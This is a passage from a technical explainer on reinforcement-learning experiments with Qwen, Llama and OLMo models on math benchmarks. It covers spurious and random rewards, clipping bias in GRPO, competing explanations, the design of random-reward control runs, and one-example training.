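| True | The correct answer | Correctness and format | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer | Self-agreement and format | +27.1 |
| Incorrect label | A common wrong answer | Plausibility and format | +24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | Nothing | +21.4 |
| Format | Any boxed answer | Format | +13.8 |

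After 300 steps of training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the format reward had produced a smaller gain than the random reward, even though it carries more information. Better formatting probably accounts for most of the format reward's gain. Before training, the scoring program could extract an answer from only 78.9 percent of the model's responses. If the unreadable responses were as accurate as the rest, perfect formatting would have raised the score from 49.4 to 49.4/0.789 = 62.6 percent, and training with the format reward raised it to 63.2. Training with the random reward raised it to 70.8, so better formatting is unlikely to explain all of that gain.

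Shao and colleagues doubt that format explains much. The untrained model gave readable answers 93.1 percent of the time with the prompt from *A Sober Look* and 84.1 percent with the dummy Latin, but it scored lower with the first prompt, 61.6 against 68.8. The prompt affects how well the model solves problems as well as how it reports the answers, so these figures don't rule out a large format gain under one fixed prompt.

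The rewards differ more clearly on AIME. On the 2024 problems, true rewards added 15.3 points, the format reward 10.3, and incorrect labels and random rewards 10.2 each. On the 2025 problems, which are newer than all the models in the study, true rewards had a clear lead, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. A gain of 4.5 points is little more than one problem out of 30.

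Researchers still dispute why random rewards raise scores. Shao and colleagues favour an explanation based on clipping, which Chen et al. reject. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the rise on MATH-500 to memorised answers, and Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. A control run doesn't require an answer, because it measures only how much the score rises when the reward carries no information.

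Most of the effect disappeared on models from other families. OLMo2-7B started at 9.0 percent on MATH-500 and gained about 15.5 points from true rewards, but no other reward produced a significant gain. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started at 36.8 percent and gained about 7 points with either true rewards or majority voting, while the spurious rewards did not raise its score and sometimes lowered it. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters improved clearly with every reward except the random one. Shao and colleagues also found that smaller models were less likely to benefit from random rewards.

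The same pattern appeared in tests of a published method, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which trains a model on unlabelled test questions using its own majority answers as the labels. TTRL worked consistently on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, did nothing for the others. Tests on Qwen alone would have made it look like a general method for learning without labels.

### The code-writing habit

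To find out what the spurious rewards were changing, Shao and colleagues looked at Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code without running it, which they call *code reasoning*. Asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), for example, the model wrote a short program for the distance formula, wrote the "output" itself, 10.816653826391969, and then gave the correct answer, 3√13.

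Before training, 65 percent of the model's MATH-500 responses contained code, and 60.9 percent of those were correct. The June 2025 version of the paper gives the accuracy of responses without code as 28.0 percent in the text but 35.0 percent in a table. Only the lower figure is consistent with the model's overall score, since 0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 = 49.4.

The share of responses with code rose to about 90 percent within 15 steps with the majority-vote, format and incorrect-label rewards. With random rewards, it rose more slowly but eventually reached 95.6 percent. With true rewards, it rose at first, then fell as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary prose.

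Shao and colleagues sorted the 500 test problems by whether the model used code before and after 150 steps of training. The table shows their percentages for two of the arms, converted to numbers of problems.

| Style before → after | True rewards: problems | Solved before → after | Random rewards: problems | Solved before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code → code | 165 | 105 → 119 | 268 | 164 → 155 |
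| Code → prose | 160 | 93 → 125 | 57 | 34 → 41 |
| Prose → code | 72 | 20 → 56 | 142 | 34 → 98 |
| Prose → prose | 103 | 29 → 91 | 33 | 15 → 31 |
| All | 500 | 247 → 391 | 500 | 247 → 325 |

With random rewards, the model solved 78 more problems than before, and 64 of these came from problems where it switched from prose to code. It did slightly worse on problems where it used code both times. With true rewards, by contrast, the largest improvement was on problems where the model used prose both times, where the number solved rose from 29 to 91.

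Averaged over the rewards, switching from prose to code accounted for 58.3 percent of the gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 78.7 percent for the 1.5-billion-parameter version. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, 93.9 percent of the gain came from problems where it switched from code to prose. Before training, it used code in 92.2 percent of its responses, but was right only 39.9 percent of the time with code, compared with 61.5 percent without. Training moved each model towards the style in which it was already more accurate.

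These breakdowns don't prove that the change of style caused the gain. The model may use code on problems that are easier anyway, and because the problems are grouped by what it did after training, the groups can differ in difficulty. In the random arm, for example, the 33 problems that stayed in prose had a starting accuracy of 45 percent, compared with 24 percent for those that switched to code. Answer format could also matter. Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math often repeats itself, and that responses with code mostly avoid this. If the repetitive responses reached the length limit before boxing an answer, part of the apparent advantage of code would come from finishing the response.

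Interventions give better evidence. If code causes the higher scores, making a model use it should help Qwen2.5-Math and hurt models that are bad at it. Shao and colleagues first tried this on untrained models by adding a sentence to the prompt that proposed using Python. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15.0 points but lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's by 21.6, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's by 28.6 and Qwen2.5-7B's by 19.4. They then trained models with a reward for any response containing the word "python". Within 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in more than 99 percent of its responses. The Qwen2.5-Math models gained at least as much from this training as they had from the prompt, while the other models improved little.

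The opposite intervention gave a more mixed result. Shao and colleagues combined three of the rewards with a ban on code, so that a response containing "python" earned nothing. Under the ban, the format reward no longer improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as the code account predicts. But rewarding incorrect labels worked as well as before on MATH-500 and only somewhat less well on AMC and AIME, so something besides code must have contributed. True rewards also still produced gains. For OLMo2-7B-SFT, which writes code 98 percent of the time but does it badly, the ban turned losses into gains of 8.9 points with the format reward and 5.5 with incorrect labels.

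Less repetition may also contribute to the gains. Rewarding responses that repeated no string more than ten times also improved the Qwen2.5-Math models, but did little or nothing for the rest. Spurious gains can also occur without code. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on Operation and Counterfactual tasks, although it almost never wrote code before or after training. A researcher therefore can't rule out a spurious gain just because a model rarely writes code, and needs to run the control on the model and task in question.

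### Comparing the arms

The main arm's gain over the base model combines the effect of the reward with other effects of training, such as better formatting and stronger habits. The random arm also includes these other effects, at least in part, so the difference between the arms is the evidence for the reward. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this difference is 7.7 points, about a quarter of the reported gain, and it doesn't depend on which baseline is used.

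The difference depends on when the researcher measures it. After 150 steps, the model scored 78.2 percent with true rewards and 65.0 percent with random ones, a lead of 13.2 points. By step 300 the lead had shrunk to 7.7 points, because the random-reward run was still improving while the true-reward run had almost stopped. A study that ended at step 150 would have credited the reward with an effect about 1.7 times as large. Researchers can avoid this problem by publishing both curves or by fixing the final step in advance.

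The gain credited to correctness information also depends on which control the researcher chooses. Shao and colleagues' true reward requires a readable answer as well as a correct one, so its lead over random rewards includes any benefit from learning the format. Comparing it with the format arm removes that benefit, but the lead grows to 15.3 points because the format arm did worse than the random one. A cautious reader would credit correctness information only with the smaller lead over random rewards. A study claiming that a new reward works better than ordinary correctness checking needs a third arm with the ordinary reward, since beating random rewards is little evidence for that claim.

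A paper's claim is best supported when accuracy rises with the paper's own reward and stays flat with random rewards. This result shows that the information in the reward caused the gain, as far as one model and one test can show. Mao and colleagues found a clear case in OLMo-2-7B. They took many of its published *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved at different points in pretraining, and trained each for 500 steps on simple arithmetic word problems generated for the study. The checkpoint from the end of the main pretraining stage started at 2.5 percent accuracy. True rewards raised its accuracy by an average of 79.5 points, and random rewards raised it by 4.3. Mao and colleagues call a model in this state *receptive*.

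A control run with random rewards can also show no improvement because it was too short. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved within 50 steps with the other rewards but took more than 100 steps to improve with random ones, so a 50-step control would have missed the effect.

If neither true nor random rewards improve a model, the comparison doesn't show whether the true reward is useful in general. An early OLMo-2 checkpoint, which Mao and colleagues call *dormant*, gained 0.4 points from true rewards and 0.5 from random ones, presumably because it was too weak at arithmetic to learn from either. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct also hardly improved with any reward. It had already been through reinforcement learning, and Shao and colleagues suspect that it had little left to gain.

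When the random arm achieves part of the main arm's gain, as it did for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, only the rest of the gain can be attributed to the paper's reward. If the random arm matches the main arm, that test gives no evidence that the reward caused any of the gain. The reward may still have had an effect that the test can't detect, for instance because both models are near the highest score that its format or difficulty allows. A harder or newer test might show a difference between them, as AIME 2025 did for Shao and colleagues' models.

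Runs with random rewards sometimes end at very different accuracies. Mao and colleagues used random rewards and eight seeds to train an OLMo-2 checkpoint from shortly after the start of *mid-training*, a later stage of pretraining with more carefully chosen data. Accuracy began at 13.5 percent and rose by 26.8 points on average, but that average was not typical of the runs. Four runs ended between 59.0 and 77.5 percent. The other four must then have averaged between about 8 and 17 percent, close to where they started. A researcher with only one random run could have reported either little change or a gain of more than 45 points. Mao and colleagues call models that improve with random rewards *autodidactic*, or self-taught, but this property was not stable during mid-training. Across the twelve mid-training checkpoints they tested, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded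 10 points at only three.

When results vary this much between runs, choosing which run to report can defeat the purpose of the control. The proof that random rewards carry no information applies to the training, but picking the run with the best test score uses the answer key. Mao and colleagues show that choosing among eight runs can bring back at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information. Even that little can change the score a lot. In the example above, the best run gained 64 points, while the average gain was 26.8. The fair comparison is therefore between the averages of the two arms at a step fixed in advance.

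A rising random arm does not by itself show that true rewards taught the model nothing either. Shao and colleagues lean towards that conclusion in the June 2025 version of their paper, where they present the results as support for the hypothesis that RLVR, at the scale of open research, brings out abilities the model already has and does not teach new ones. In the abstract of the February 2026 revision, they claim only that the gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

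The narrower claim is easier to defend, because two kinds of training can produce similar scores by different means. The random arm shows that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could gain 21 points without any information about correctness. It doesn't show that the main arm gained its first 21 points the same way, and the breakdown of the 500 problems suggests it didn't. With true rewards, the model moved away from code and became far more accurate in prose, and it still improved when code earned no reward. OLMo2-7B and the receptive OLMo-2 checkpoint gained from true rewards but gained little or nothing from random ones. True rewards may have taught these models something new, or may have made them more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve, and a random arm can't show which.

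## Why random rewards can raise scores

Training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points. This is puzzling because every response has an expected advantage of zero when rewards are random, so the updates should cancel on average.

A good model's high accuracy doesn't by itself explain why random rewards can raise scores. Shao and colleagues point out that when most responses are correct, random rewards and random penalties both go mostly to correct responses. If 12 of 16 responses are correct, a coin flip for each response rewards six of the correct ones on average and penalises the other six. Clay and colleagues suggest that random rewards strengthen the responses a model is already more likely to produce, because those are sampled more often. In GRPO, this explanation is also incomplete, because those responses are penalised more often too.

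Many experiments show what the averages predict. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker's errors with $J$, which is 1 minus the share of wrong answers it accepts minus the share of right answers it rejects. For a fair coin, $J = 1 - 0.5 - 0.5 = 0$. They cite Rad, who predicts aimless drift at this value and finds no learning in experiments on code generation. In Lv's experiments on mathematics, flipping the rewards on half of the questions also stopped learning. An explanation of the Qwen result therefore also has to explain why other experiments showed no gain.

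### The clipping account

Upward and downward pushes cancel only if GRPO treats them alike, and clipping can make it treat them differently. Shao and colleagues derive this effect of clipping in an appendix to the June 2025 version of their paper. In each training step, they collect 1,024 responses and make eight updates from them, using 128 responses at a time. By the second update, the model's probabilities for the responses have already changed from what they were when it wrote them.

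Let $\rho$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. For a response with advantage $A$, GRPO maximises the following quantity for each token:

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

The clip function keeps $\rho$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and Shao and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2. If $A$ is positive, the quantity stops growing once $\rho$ reaches 1.2, so the upward push stops there. If $A$ is negative, the downward push stops once $\rho$ falls below 0.8. With random rewards, every token is equally exposed to both kinds of push.

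| Ratio $\rho$ | Push from rewarded responses | Push from penalised responses | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Up | None | Up |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | Up | Down | None |
| Above 1.2 | None | Down | Down |

The size of the average push follows from the expected advantage being zero. Let $\mu$ be the contribution of the positive advantages to that expectation:

$$\mu = P(A>0)\;\mathbb{E}[A \mid A>0]$$

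The negative advantages must then contribute $-\mu$. The two contributions cancel inside the band, but only $+\mu$ remains below it and only $-\mu$ above it. $\mu$ is about 0.48 for fair coin tosses and groups of 16.

As described so far, clipping only pulls a token's probability back towards its value when the model sampled the token. The pull becomes lopsided because no probability can exceed 1, as a comparison between a token that had a probability of 0.90 and one that had 0.05 shows.

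| Probability when sampled | Lower limit (× 0.8) | Upper limit (× 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.72 | 1.08 |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The unlikely token, which started at 0.05, passes its upper limit after rising one percentage point. If chance lifts it to 0.07, a ratio of 1.4, rewarded responses that contain it no longer push it up, but penalised ones still push it down, so it tends to lose what it gained. The likely token, which started at 0.9, can never reach its upper limit of 1.08, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Even at 0.99 its ratio is only 1.1, and the pushes still cancel. Clipping affects it only if it falls below 0.72, and then the average push is upward. The same is true of every token that started above 1/1.2, or about 0.83.

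The next batch starts from the new probabilities, so a likely token keeps the probability it gains by chance, while an unlikely one tends to lose it. Shao and colleagues conjecture that over many batches this concentrates the model's output on what it already tends to write. The bias exists in every model, but it raises scores only if the habits it strengthens are good. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of reasoning in code is a good one, while the Llama and OLMo2 models either don't write code or write it badly.

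### Training without clipping

If clipping causes the gain, removing it should remove the gain. Shao and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B in three ways: deleting the clipping from the loss, making a single update from all 1,024 responses, or collecting only 128 responses per step and updating once. With one update per batch, the ratio is exactly 1 when the software calculates the gradient, so clipping has no effect even if it is on.

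With clipping, the average probability of the model's tokens rose, code became more common, and accuracy rose by about 21 points. Without clipping, token probabilities stayed roughly level, and there was no robust gain in accuracy in 650 steps. This difference in accuracy held on average over several seeds.

When Shao and colleagues deleted clipping from the loss, results varied widely across seeds, and some runs reached high accuracy. The runs with one update per batch stayed within a narrow range, but that may be because they made only an eighth as many updates. These experiments suggest that clipping makes the gain more reliable, but they also show that a model can gain without it. The June 2025 version of the paper leaves the exact mechanism to future work, whereas the abstract of the February 2026 revision presents clipping bias as the explanation.

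In 2025, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested the bias without a language model, using a *two-armed bandit*, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between two options and receives a reward each time. They gave both options the same average reward. Training with REINFORCE, the standard policy-gradient method, favoured neither option, but training with GRPO drifted towards whichever option the learner was more likely to choose at the start.

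The clipping account predicts a change in this direction, and neither mathematical habits nor memorised answers could have produced it. GRPO, unlike REINFORCE, also divides by the standard deviation, but clipping is the likelier cause. If both options draw their rewards from the same distribution, their advantages still average zero after the division, so it cannot favour either one.

Oertell and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH with four algorithms. Two of them, RLoo and REBEL, are designed to follow the true policy gradient. RLoo compares each reward with the average of the other rewards in the group and does not clip. REBEL uses regression to match changes in the relative probability of two responses to the difference between their rewards. Under both, performance rose with true rewards but stayed flat with random ones. The other two were GRPO and PPO, the older algorithm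 from which GRPO takes its clipping rule. Under these, random rewards could raise or lower performance considerably.

The RLoo result fits the steady runs of Shao and colleagues. GRPO with one update per batch is almost the same method as RLoo, apart from how much each scales the difference between a reward and the group mean. With 16 responses, RLoo multiplies this difference by 16/15, while GRPO multiplies it by about 2 because the standard deviation of fair coin tosses is close to 0.5.

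The GRPO result fits the clipping explanation less well, because performance rose with one seed and fell with another. If clipping always favoured the same helpful behaviour, performance should have risen with both seeds. Random drift in a single run can evidently outweigh the bias from clipping, at least in some set-ups.

### The case against clipping

Chen et al. (December 2025; ICLR 2026) trained the same model several times with Shao and colleagues' main settings, including the same training questions, coin-toss rewards, groups of 16 and a clip of 0.2. They got almost the opposite result. Accuracy on MATH-500 could fall with clipping and often rose without it.

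They also argue that clipping happens too rarely to matter. The share of clipped tokens never exceeded 0.2 percent and averaged about 0.1 percent. To estimate the effect of clipping, they split the training objective for a response into two parts. The *raw term* is the sum of $\rho A$ over all the tokens, and the *clipping correction* is how much clipping at the upper limit changes that sum. For 4,096-token responses and their learning rate, they calculate that the raw term is at least about 17 times as large as the correction.

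This ratio is weaker evidence against the clipping account than it seems. With random rewards, the raw term changes direction from update to update and largely cancels, while a bias can keep pushing the same way. In a simple model of movement along a line, random pushes of 17 units add up to a typical distance of about $17\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ updates, and a steady push of 1 unit adds up to $n$. The steady push has the larger effect after $17^2 = 289$ updates, and Shao and colleagues' 300 training steps contain 2,400 updates. The real clipping correction is probably much less steady, and the true ratio may be well above 17, so this model does not show that the clipping account is right. But the correction's small size alone cannot refute that account, and the gains without clipping are stronger evidence against it.

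Chen et al. do find that clipping has a clear effect on entropy, the spread of the model's probabilities. Entropy fell steadily in the runs with clipping and rose in the runs without it. They explain the rise with a calculation that also helps with the original puzzle. Suppose a model chooses between two options with probabilities $\beta$ and $1-\beta$, and trains on random rewards without clipping. The direction in which entropy moves, on average, depends on the sign of

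$$\Phi = 1 + (1 - 2\beta)\,\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

Entropy falls when $\Phi$ is positive and rises when it is negative. For an even choice, with $\beta = 0.5$, $\Phi$ is 1, so random rewards make the model more decided. For $\beta = 0.9$, $\Phi$ is $1 - 0.8 \times \ln 9 = -0.76$, so they make it less decided. The sign changes at a $\beta$ of about 0.82. Random rewards can therefore change the model's average behaviour even though the average update is zero. This effect is proportional to the square of the step size, so an analysis that ignores such terms predicts no change in entropy.

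Lower entropy doesn't explain the gains either, because accuracy sometimes rose while entropy was rising. Concentrating probability on the model's most likely answers raises accuracy if those answers are right and lowers it if they are wrong. When Chen et al. replaced the training questions with harder ones from past AIME contests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated for 20 passes through the data with little improvement. Two stronger models, QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, improved steadily in the early passes.

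Chen et al. regard clipping mainly as a stabiliser. Without it, R1-Distill-Llama-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent within 100 steps, but around step 150 the gradients became enormous and accuracy dropped sharply.

### Strength as an explanation

To explain who benefits, Chen et al. turn to how often the model is already right. Suppose $n$ of the $G$ responses to a question are correct. With true rewards, each correct response scores $1 - n/G$ above the group mean, which makes a total of $n(1 - n/G)$. Random rewards miss some correct responses and reward some wrong ones. Chen et al. call the resulting shortfall in the total for correct responses the *damage*, $\Delta$, and calculate its mean and variance:

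$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \frac{n(G-n)}{G}, \qquad \text{Var}(\Delta) = \frac{n(G-n)}{4G}$$

| Correct responses out of 16 | Expected damage | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| 14 | 1.75 | 0.44 |

A model that is right 14 times out of 16 suffers less damage than one that is right half the time, and the damage varies less. This matches the training curves in Chen et al., which were smooth for models that started near 70 percent accuracy and fluctuated more for those that started near 50 percent.

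The calculation explains why strong models are steadier, but not why they gain. The expected damage equals the total that true rewards would have given to the correct responses, so under random rewards those responses receive nothing on average. The damage is small for a strong model only because true rewards would have given its correct responses little in total. The formulas are also symmetrical, so a model that is right twice out of 16 has the same expected damage and variance as one that is right 14 times. Chen et al. add that once a model is right more than half the time, the share of the damage that comes from rewarding wrong responses shrinks as accuracy rises, but random rewards still give no average push towards correct responses.

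Their experiments are more persuasive than this model. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, gained about as much from random rewards as Qwen2.5-Math-7B did, although ordinary Llama models get worse. The gains are therefore not limited to Qwen, but the distilled Llama is the only evidence from another family, since QwQ-32B also comes from Alibaba. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not gain similarly, though Shao and colleagues saw it improve, only after more than 100 steps.

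The distilled Llama differs from ordinary Llama models in style as well as strength, because it was trained to write long solutions like DeepSeek-R1's. Chen et al. limited its responses to 8,192 tokens. If some responses hit that limit before reaching an answer, training that merely shortened them would also have raised the score. The comparison therefore can't show whether the gain depended on the model's strength or came from shortening its responses.

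### The model and the prompt

A stronger model usually writes better responses, so ordinary training can't show whether the gain depends on the responses or on the model that learns from them. Mao and colleagues separated these factors using two OLMo-2-7B checkpoints, one from the end of main pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training.

Each of the two checkpoints generated a set of responses, and the researchers assigned random rewards to them. They then trained both checkpoints on each set, with the same rewards, for 500 updates, and repeated this 16 times.

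| Responses written by | Learner | Starting accuracy | Average gain | Accuracy of best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5 | +0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5 | +4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5 | +2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5 | +13.7 | 57.0 |

The later checkpoint gained more from both sets. Response quality can't explain this, because the coin flips rewarded the same wrong answers and left the same right ones unrewarded for both learners. Quality may still matter, since both learners gained more on average from the later checkpoint's responses. Mao and colleagues accept that Chen et al.'s account could explain that difference.

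Most of the evidence that the learner matters comes from the comparison that used the later checkpoint's own responses. The average gain there is still about 11.7 points without the best run. With the earlier checkpoint's responses, the later checkpoint gained 4.5 points on average, but one run gained 66.5 points and the other 15 averaged only about 0.4.

Whether random rewards raise scores also depends on the prompt. In the random-token experiment described earlier, random rewards raised scores only when the prompt kept the mathematics instruction. Mao and colleagues report the same pattern for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Neither prompt contained a problem that the model could solve, so the accuracy of its responses during training can't explain the difference.

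The instruction told the model to solve a mathematics problem, show its reasoning and put the final answer on a line after four hash signs. This described the kind of response the test requires without giving the answer. Part of the gain may come from following this format or writing out the steps more often. Mao and colleagues allow that the model may simply learn to produce correct responses more reliably.

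They use the term *reachability* for how far, and how readily, training can improve a model from its current state. The definition fixes a starting checkpoint $\theta_0$, a training budget $B$ and a set $\mathfrak{A}$ of permitted training procedures:

$$\text{Reach}_B(\theta_0) = \sup_{\mathcal{A} \in \mathfrak{A}} \mathbb{E}\big[J(\mathcal{A}_B(\theta_0))\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{A}_B(\theta_0)$ is the model that procedure $\mathcal{A}$ produces within the budget, and $J$ is now its score on the task. The expectation averages over the random choices in training, and the supremum is the best average score that any permitted procedure can achieve. Training with random rewards is one such procedure, so its average gain is a lower bound on the achievable improvement. Current accuracy can predict that improvement poorly. For example, two OLMo checkpoints both started at 3.5 percent, but their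 best runs with true rewards reached 8.5 and 55 percent.

Their theorem makes precise the earlier point that random rewards can't leak the answer key. If $R$ is the reward, $C$ the correctness of the response, $X$ the question and $H$ the training history, then

$$I(R; C \mid H, X) = 0$$

The left side is the *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing the reward reduces uncertainty about correctness. It is zero because the coin flip doesn't depend on the question, the response or anything that happened before.

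A model can improve without this information because the question already determines the answer. For example, "the sum of the first ten odd numbers" can only be 100, but a weak model lacks a reliable way to work it out. Training can make an existing method more reliable without revealing any answers. The theorem doesn't imply that this will happen, though, and is equally consistent with a fall in accuracy.

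### Three stages of pretraining

As pretraining went on, OLMo-2 went from dormant (gaining little from any reward) to receptive (gaining only from true rewards) to autodidactic (gaining from random rewards too). On arithmetic, it was dormant after 34 billion tokens, receptive after 3,896 billion, and first autodidactic 5 billion tokens into mid-training.

The timing depends on the task. After 462 billion tokens, true rewards could raise the model's score to 97.5 percent on questions that required looking up invented facts, but only to 8.5 percent on arithmetic. On programming problems, gains from true and random rewards first appeared together, in mid-training. The order was similar for OLMo-3-7B, though large gains from random rewards came later in mid-training. None of the SmolLM2-1.7B checkpoints that Mao and colleagues tested passed the receptive stage.

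The gains from random rewards appeared and disappeared during mid-training, so calling the autodidactic state a "stage" overstates its stability. There is much stronger evidence that a model must first become receptive than that it then stays autodidactic.

### Comparing the explanations

The three accounts do best on different observations.

| Observation | Clipping bias | Strength of the model | State of the model and prompt |
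|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained consistently with clipping in Shao and colleagues' runs | Explains it | Partly | Partly |
| Scores sometimes rose without clipping | Does not explain it | Compatible | Compatible |
| Scores stayed flat with RLoo and REBEL | Explains it | Does not explain it | Does not explain it |
| GRPO drifted to the likelier of two equal options | Explains it | Does not explain it | Does not explain it |
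| A distilled Llama gained, but ordinary Llama models did not | Possibly | Explains it | Possibly |
| Two checkpoints gained differently from the same responses and rewards | Possibly | Does not explain it | Explains it |
| Random tokens helped only with the mathematics instruction | Possibly | Does not explain it | Explains it |

The flat scores with RLoo count against the explanation based on strength. The damage calculation uses only the difference between each reward and the group mean, and RLoo uses the same difference up to a constant factor. If low damage were enough to raise scores, Qwen2.5-Math-7B should have improved with RLoo too.

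Mao and colleagues argue that their two experiments go beyond the clipping account, but a version of it could be consistent with both. Two checkpoints give different probabilities to the same tokens, so clipping can affect them differently. An instruction to solve a mathematics problem also changes which kinds of text are likely, and so which habits a bias towards likely text would strengthen. These results don't include a comparison of runs with and without clipping, so this explanation is only a possibility. Reachability measures the response to training but doesn't identify what changes inside the model, a question Mao and colleagues leave to future work.

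Memorised test answers are another possible explanation, which *Reasoning or Memorization?* and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* favour for the Qwen gains. But memorisation can hardly explain the gains on Mao and colleagues' newly generated arithmetic problems.

The accounts are partly compatible. Random updates change a model's behavior, clipping can bias that change toward what the model already tends to do, and the model and prompt determine whether this raises scores. This fits most of the results, but not the conflicting findings on whether Qwen2.5-Math-7B does better with or without clipping. Chen et al. used different training software with its default prompt, and this model's accuracy is very sensitive to the prompt. The software, the prompt, or chance might explain the conflict.

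A random-reward control run therefore needs the same algorithm as the main run, including the same clipping limit and number of updates per batch. If scores stay flat in a control that uses RLOO or one update per batch, a main run that used GRPO with eight updates per batch could still show a spurious gain.

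## Reducing the training data to one example and the loss to its parts

A control run with random rewards leaves the rest of the recipe unchanged, including the training problems and the other terms of the loss. Researchers can test these parts by *ablation*, which means removing part of a system to see how much the result depends on it. In a study from April 2025, later published at NeurIPS, Wang and colleagues cut the training data down to a single problem and switched the terms of the loss on and off.

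### One problem, copied 128 times

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for 500 steps on 1,209 problems picked at random from DeepScaleR. They recorded the model's accuracy on each problem in every pass through the data and ranked the problems by how much that accuracy varied. Then they trained the original model on just one problem. Each batch held 128 copies of the problem, and the model wrote eight responses to each copy, for a total of 1,024 responses per step.

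In the top-ranked problem, the pressure $P$ of wind on a sail is proportional to the sail's area $A$ and to the cube of the wind's speed $V$. At 8 miles per hour, the pressure on 2 square feet is 4 pounds, and the model has to find the speed at which the pressure on 4 square feet is 32 pounds. Putting the first set of values into $P = kAV^3$ gives $4 = k \times 2 \times 512$, so $k = 1/256$. The second set then gives $V^3 = 2048$, so $V \approx 12.699$.

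The answer key gives 12.8, which is slightly wrong. The untrained model could usually do every step before the final cube root, and it did fairly well on that step too. In 128 attempts, it answered 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8 percent of cases and 12.8 in 6.3 percent. If the checker accepted only 12.8, then at the start of training the model's most accurate answers received no reward, and about 40 percent of the groups of eight responses contained a rewarded one.

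| Training problems | MATH-500 | Average of six mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| The sail problem | 72.8 | 35.0 |
| One geometry problem | 73.6 | 35.7 |
| Both of these | 74.8 | 36.6 |
| All 1,209 | 73.6 | 35.9 |

The best-known figure from the study, a rise from 36.0 to 73.6 percent, came from training on the geometry problem, which ranked thirteenth. The sail problem did almost as well. All these scores come from the checkpoint with the best test average. A gain of 37.6 points means 188 more correct answers out of 500. No single exercise contains the mathematics needed for all of those, so nearly all of that ability must have been in the model already.

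The choice of problem mattered less than one might expect. Wang and colleagues trained on 14 problems, one at a time, and 12 of them raised the best MATH-500 score by 28 to 38 points. A problem with a wrong label still added 18 points and one that was too hard added 9, even though both almost never produced a reward. The subject of the problem didn't predict where the model improved. The model got 66.1 percent of the number theory questions right after training on one number theory problem, and 82.3 percent after training on a precalculus problem.

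### Improvement after the problem is solved

The model was already solving the training problem nearly every time before step 100, but its test scores kept rising after that. With the sail problem, the six-test average rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. With the geometry problem, it rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Wang and colleagues call this *post-saturation generalization*.

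Training on one example can keep improving the model even when it almost always answers correctly, because the entropy term keeps its responses varied enough to include an occasional mistake. GRPO gives every response an advantage of zero when all eight in a group are correct. If one is wrong, its advantage is −2.65 and each of the other seven gets +0.38, which pushes the model strongly away from the mistake. Wang and colleagues confirmed that the reward gradient stayed above zero after step 100. Without the entropy term, the model improved little after step 150.

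They suggest that the solved problem limits exploration. The entropy term encourages the model to try new ways of writing, and the reward penalises those that break its solution to the sail problem. They offer this as a conjecture and leave it to future work. Late in training, by step 1,860, the model's answers to the sail problem mixed the correct calculation with meaningless text in several languages, but it still wrote normal solutions to the test problems and scored 74 percent on MATH-500.

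The late improvement is also the smaller part of the total. Training on the sail problem raised the six-test average by 17.4 points, and about 14 of those points came in the first 100 steps.

### The same experiment on other models

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on the sail problem raised the MATH-500 score from 51.0 to 79.2 percent, while training on the full set raised it to 78.6. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained much less, rising from 40.8 to 45.8 percent with the sail problem and to 49.4 with both problems. In almost every Llama run, the score began to fall before step 200.

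One example also matched the full set on Llama, but only because the full set added just 2.4 points on MATH-500. The full set did clearly better on two other models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B gained 6.9 points on the six-test average from the sail problem and 11.7 from all 1,209 problems. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 3.2 percent on MATH-500 to 43.6 with one problem and 57.2 with the full set. The finding that one example works as well as a thousand therefore applies mainly to the Qwen2.5-Math models.

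### Switching off parts of the loss

For the second ablation, Wang and colleagues kept Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and the sail problem and varied the loss. The *policy loss* is the clipped objective, and *weight decay* shrinks all the model's weights slightly at each update. The other two terms are the KL penalty and the entropy term. The table gives the best score on each test.

| Active terms | Label | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
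|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 | 39.8 | 7.5 |
| Policy loss | 12.8 | 71.8 | 15.4 |
| Policy loss, weight decay | 12.8 | 71.4 | 16.3 |
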